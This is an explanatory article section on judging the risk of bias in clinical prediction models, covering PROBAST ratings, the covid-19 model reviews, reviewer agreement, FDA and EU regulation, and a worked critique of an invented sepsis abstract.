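| Analysis | Sample size, missing data, class balancing, overfitting, leakage, choice of measures | Oversampling before the split |

Moons and colleagues separate the two parts because a model and a test of it can differ in quality. A careful outside test of a badly built model gives a trustworthy result, which will often show that the model performs poorly. A well-built model can also be tested so badly that the result is unreliable.

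The reader answers each question with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", then rates the domain as low, high or unclear risk. A "no" calls for a closer look but does not settle the rating. Sepsis Watch would probably get a "no" on whether the outcome was determined without using the model's inputs, because its definition of sepsis uses some of the same measurements. Almost any sepsis model would have this problem, and a reader could reasonably decide that it matters less than a late input would.

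Some reviewers apply a stricter rule. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review from June 2026, rated a domain as high risk if any answer in it was "no" or "probably no". If a decent study had an independent 10% chance of failing each of the 18 questions, it would pass all of them only 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸).

The last step combines the domain ratings into an overall rating, and the reader can again use judgement. In an example from Moons and colleagues, a model tested only on data from its own source might be rated at high risk for analysis. The reader may lower the overall risk rating if the dataset was large, the internal validation was sound and the other three domains were at low risk.

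Readers also rate applicability, which is whether the study's patients, inputs and outcome match their own. A sound study of intensive care patients may be of little use on a general ward. The tool covers only what its developers consider essential. It has no question specifically about shortcuts, so a reader who suspects that a model's predictions rely on identifying the hospital has to raise this under data sources. It also has no question about whether using the model helped any patients.

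### The covid-19 reviews

The best-known evidence of how common these faults are comes from the first months of the pandemic. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covers 66 models from 51 studies, found in a search up to 7 April 2020. Reported AUROCs for diagnosis went above 0.99, but the reviewers rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

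One study of severe disease in children had 105 patients, only eight of them severely ill, and reported a perfect F1 score of 1.00 on the same children it had used for training. Another reported an AUROC of 0.996 after testing its model on Chinese patients with covid-19 and American patients without it, but a model that only recognised the country would have done just as well.

A common fault in the prognostic models was leaving out patients whose outcome was still unknown. Suppose that of 100 people admitted, 10 have died, 40 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital. If the last group is left out, the risk of death appears to be 20%. If four of those 50 later die, the actual risk is 14%. The reviewers also found unrepresentative control patients, overfitting and vague reporting. Hardly any studies had checked calibration.

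Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed covid-19 models that used chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a further screening for quality. The reviewers examined those 62 in detail and concluded that none was fit for clinical use because of methodological flaws or biases. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed*, most of the papers had not been through peer review. Some of the haste was understandable in an emergency. Collins and colleagues count at least 731 studies of covid-19 prediction models in the pandemic's first year.

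### Reviews from 2026

The record is not much better outside emergencies. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, another review from June 2026, made 1,417 risk-of-bias assessments of external validations and rated seven (0.5%) as low risk. Researchers had reported no check of calibration in 1,273 cases (90%). Many validations also included fewer than 100 deaths.

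That 0.5% partly reflects a strict reading of the tool. The reviewers rated 940 assessments as having a high risk of bias in the participants domain because the data came from retrospective cohorts, which can be representative. The missing calibration checks are harder to justify.

In *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 24 of 25 studies at high risk of bias. Only 11 of the 45 models had been externally tested, and only three studies explained how they had chosen their sample size. The reviewers then pooled the AUROCs of 16 models, obtained 0.815 and called this "excellent discrimination" in the abstract. Pooling cannot remove a bias that most of the studies share, so that sentence is misleading on its own.

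*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023) combined ratings from 139 reviews covering thousands of studies and found that the risk of bias had stayed roughly constant over time, despite a series of well-known papers on better methods. Some of those papers may have been too recent to have had an effect.

### Do reviewers agree?

Two people who rate the same study often disagree about what is wrong with it. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, had two reviewers rate each of 102 models with the 2019 version of the tool. The reviewers agreed on the overall rating for 90% of the models. Kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.33:

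kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two figures are compatible because the reviewers rated nearly everything as high risk. Two people who each give that rating to about 92% of models, without reading them, will agree about 85% of the time, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33. If the two ratings were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

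Agreement on single questions is a bigger concern. It ranged from 49%, about what random answers to a yes-or-no question would produce, to 97%. The 2023 metareview found kappas between 0.04 and 0.26 for whole domains. A published "high risk" rating is therefore fairly reproducible, but the stated reasons may depend on who did the rating, so a reader should check them against the paper. Reviewers can reduce the problem by agreeing on rules beforehand. For *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review from January 2026, two researchers first trained on a scoring manual they had already tested.

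The same review kept the 2019 tool instead of PROBAST+AI. Many of the studies it covered were older and did not mention details such as safeguards against leakage, so the reviewers expected the newer tool to measure missing information more than demonstrated bias. That worry is reasonable for a review comparing old studies, but a hospital about to buy a model has less reason to be lenient because it can ask the developer for the missing information.

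### Does a high-risk rating predict worse performance?

Venema and colleagues tested this on 556 models for heart disease and stroke that had been externally validated at least once. They used a short form with six of the tool's questions, which a trained assistant could answer in about 15 minutes. With this form, they rated 527 of the models (95%) at high risk of bias. They also measured how much of each model's AUROC above 0.5 was lost in external tests.

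| Rating | External tests | Median change in skill above chance | An AUROC of 0.80 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 28 | −0.9% | 0.80 |
| High risk | 1,113 | −11.7% | 0.76 |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and between tests. Models with fewer faults also tended to lose less, so the number of faults is more informative than a label that 95% of models share. But the middle half of the high-risk results ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 3%, so the rating is a poor guide to any single model. The study measured only ranking because too few papers reported calibration.

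Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, found a larger gap among 18 models for patients with brain injuries. High-risk models lost a median of 18% of their skill above chance in external tests, while low-risk models gained 8%. The low-risk group contained only four models from two development studies, and one family of models, IMPACT, accounted for 127 of the 245 external tests. Three of the six high-risk development studies had built scores for general intensive care rather than for brain injuries specifically, so a mismatch of patients may explain part of their loss.

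Both studies support taking the rating seriously, but not discarding every high-risk model. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* selected models to test on pooled patient data. Every candidate in the review it first drew on had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, so it excluded models with a high risk in the participants domain, poor applicability or imaging inputs, and tested the rest.

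### What clearance of a product means

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A test on stored images may be enough, and the manufacturer does not generally have to show that patients do better. Vendors nevertheless often present regulatory clearance as proof that a product works. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which demands the most evidence of safety and effectiveness.

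In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe the origin of their data, keep training and test data independent, and report performance for relevant patient groups. FDA guidance, draft or final, does not bind manufacturers. Some decision-support software is exempt from device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in general as "largely unregulated and non-standardised".

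Public summaries of cleared devices seldom describe the people in the tests, so a hospital should ask the vendor for the full test report. It should include the number of patients, their ages and ethnic groups, the hospitals and scanners used, and the results at the vendor's recommended threshold.

A buyer can also search the FDA's public database of recalls, but a clean record is weak evidence of accuracy, because a recall requires someone to notice a fault. Users would notice within days if a model flagged every patient, but they may not notice if it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, because they don't see the missing alerts. It is also difficult to compare recall rates between devices with and without clinical tests, because products with more users have more people to report faults.

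If the vendor cites a randomised trial, the trial needs appraising too. In *The Use of Machine Learning in Health Care*, Rasooly and Khoury summarise a review of 65 trials of tools based on machine learning or older statistical methods. Only 26% of the trials had a low overall risk of bias, and nearly 40% of the tools showed no clinical benefit over standard care.

### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, and an independent organisation must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. For such products, the AI Act also requires training, tuning and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Under the Act, manufacturers must look for biases that could harm people, achieve a suitable level of accuracy and state that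 level in the instructions for use.

These rules address many of the faults that reviewers find, but a hospital cannot rely on them yet. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. Under either date, a product on sale in December 2026 does not have to comply. The Act does not put a number on "sufficiently representative", so it is debatable whether a dataset from three university hospitals would qualify.

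### An abstract claiming 97% accuracy

Many readers see only the abstract, and McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress how much depends on its quality. This one is invented:

> Early detection of sepsis saves lives. We developed a deep-learning model using 10,000 records from a university hospital, half of them from patients with sepsis. The model used 86 routinely collected variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs. We trained it on a random 80% of the records and tested it on the rest. It achieved 97% accuracy, outperforming six other algorithms. On 1,000 records from a second hospital, with the same share of sepsis, accuracy was 95%. The model is ready for clinical use.

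The claim that "early detection of sepsis saves lives" may be true of detection in general, but the study did not measure whether the model detects sepsis earlier than staff do.

The abstract describes the data as "10,000 records from a university hospital, half of them from patients with sepsis." It does not give the number of patients, so the same person could be in both the training and test sets. It does not define sepsis either. The researchers chose the 50% share themselves. The comparison group also matters, because patients recovering from a planned knee operation are much easier to tell from septic patients than people with a fever and a chest infection are.

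The abstract lists "86 routinely collected variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and drugs" but omits when staff recorded them. "Drugs" could include the antibiotics that a doctor prescribed after diagnosing sepsis.

When researchers train a model on a random 80% of the records and test it on the rest, readers need to know whether they filled in missing values, chose input variables or balanced the classes before the split. A random split also puts earlier and later patients in both sets.

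**"It achieved 97% accuracy, outperforming six other algorithms."** With 2,000 test records, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, so chance is not the main concern. Accuracy does not show how many of the 60 errors were missed cases and how many were false alarms. On a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, the PPV would be 100% if all were missed cases and about 25% if all were false alarms. The abstract gives no calibration result. If the researchers picked the best of seven algorithms by test score, the 97% is also slightly too high.

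**"On 1,000 records from a second hospital, with the same share of sepsis, accuracy was 95%."** This is the strongest evidence in the abstract. Neither patient overlap between the first hospital's training and test sets nor a shortcut peculiar to that hospital can explain this accuracy. But doctors at both hospitals give antibiotics to patients they believe have sepsis, so a model that uses treatment to identify sepsis would also score well at the second hospital.

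Nothing in the abstract supports the claim that the model is ready for clinical use. The study did not run the model on live data or compare care with and without it.

The answer to the PROBAST+AI question about whether the inputs would be available at the moment of use is "no information", and this missing fact would change the verdict most. If the full paper shows that every input was stored at least six hours before diagnosis and before anyone ordered a culture or antibiotics, the model would be a remarkable advance, even if a fairer comparison group cut its accuracy to 85%. A hospital should then start a silent trial. If the inputs run up to discharge, the model has mostly learned which patients doctors treated for sepsis, and the hospital should reject it, even if it performs well at more hospitals.
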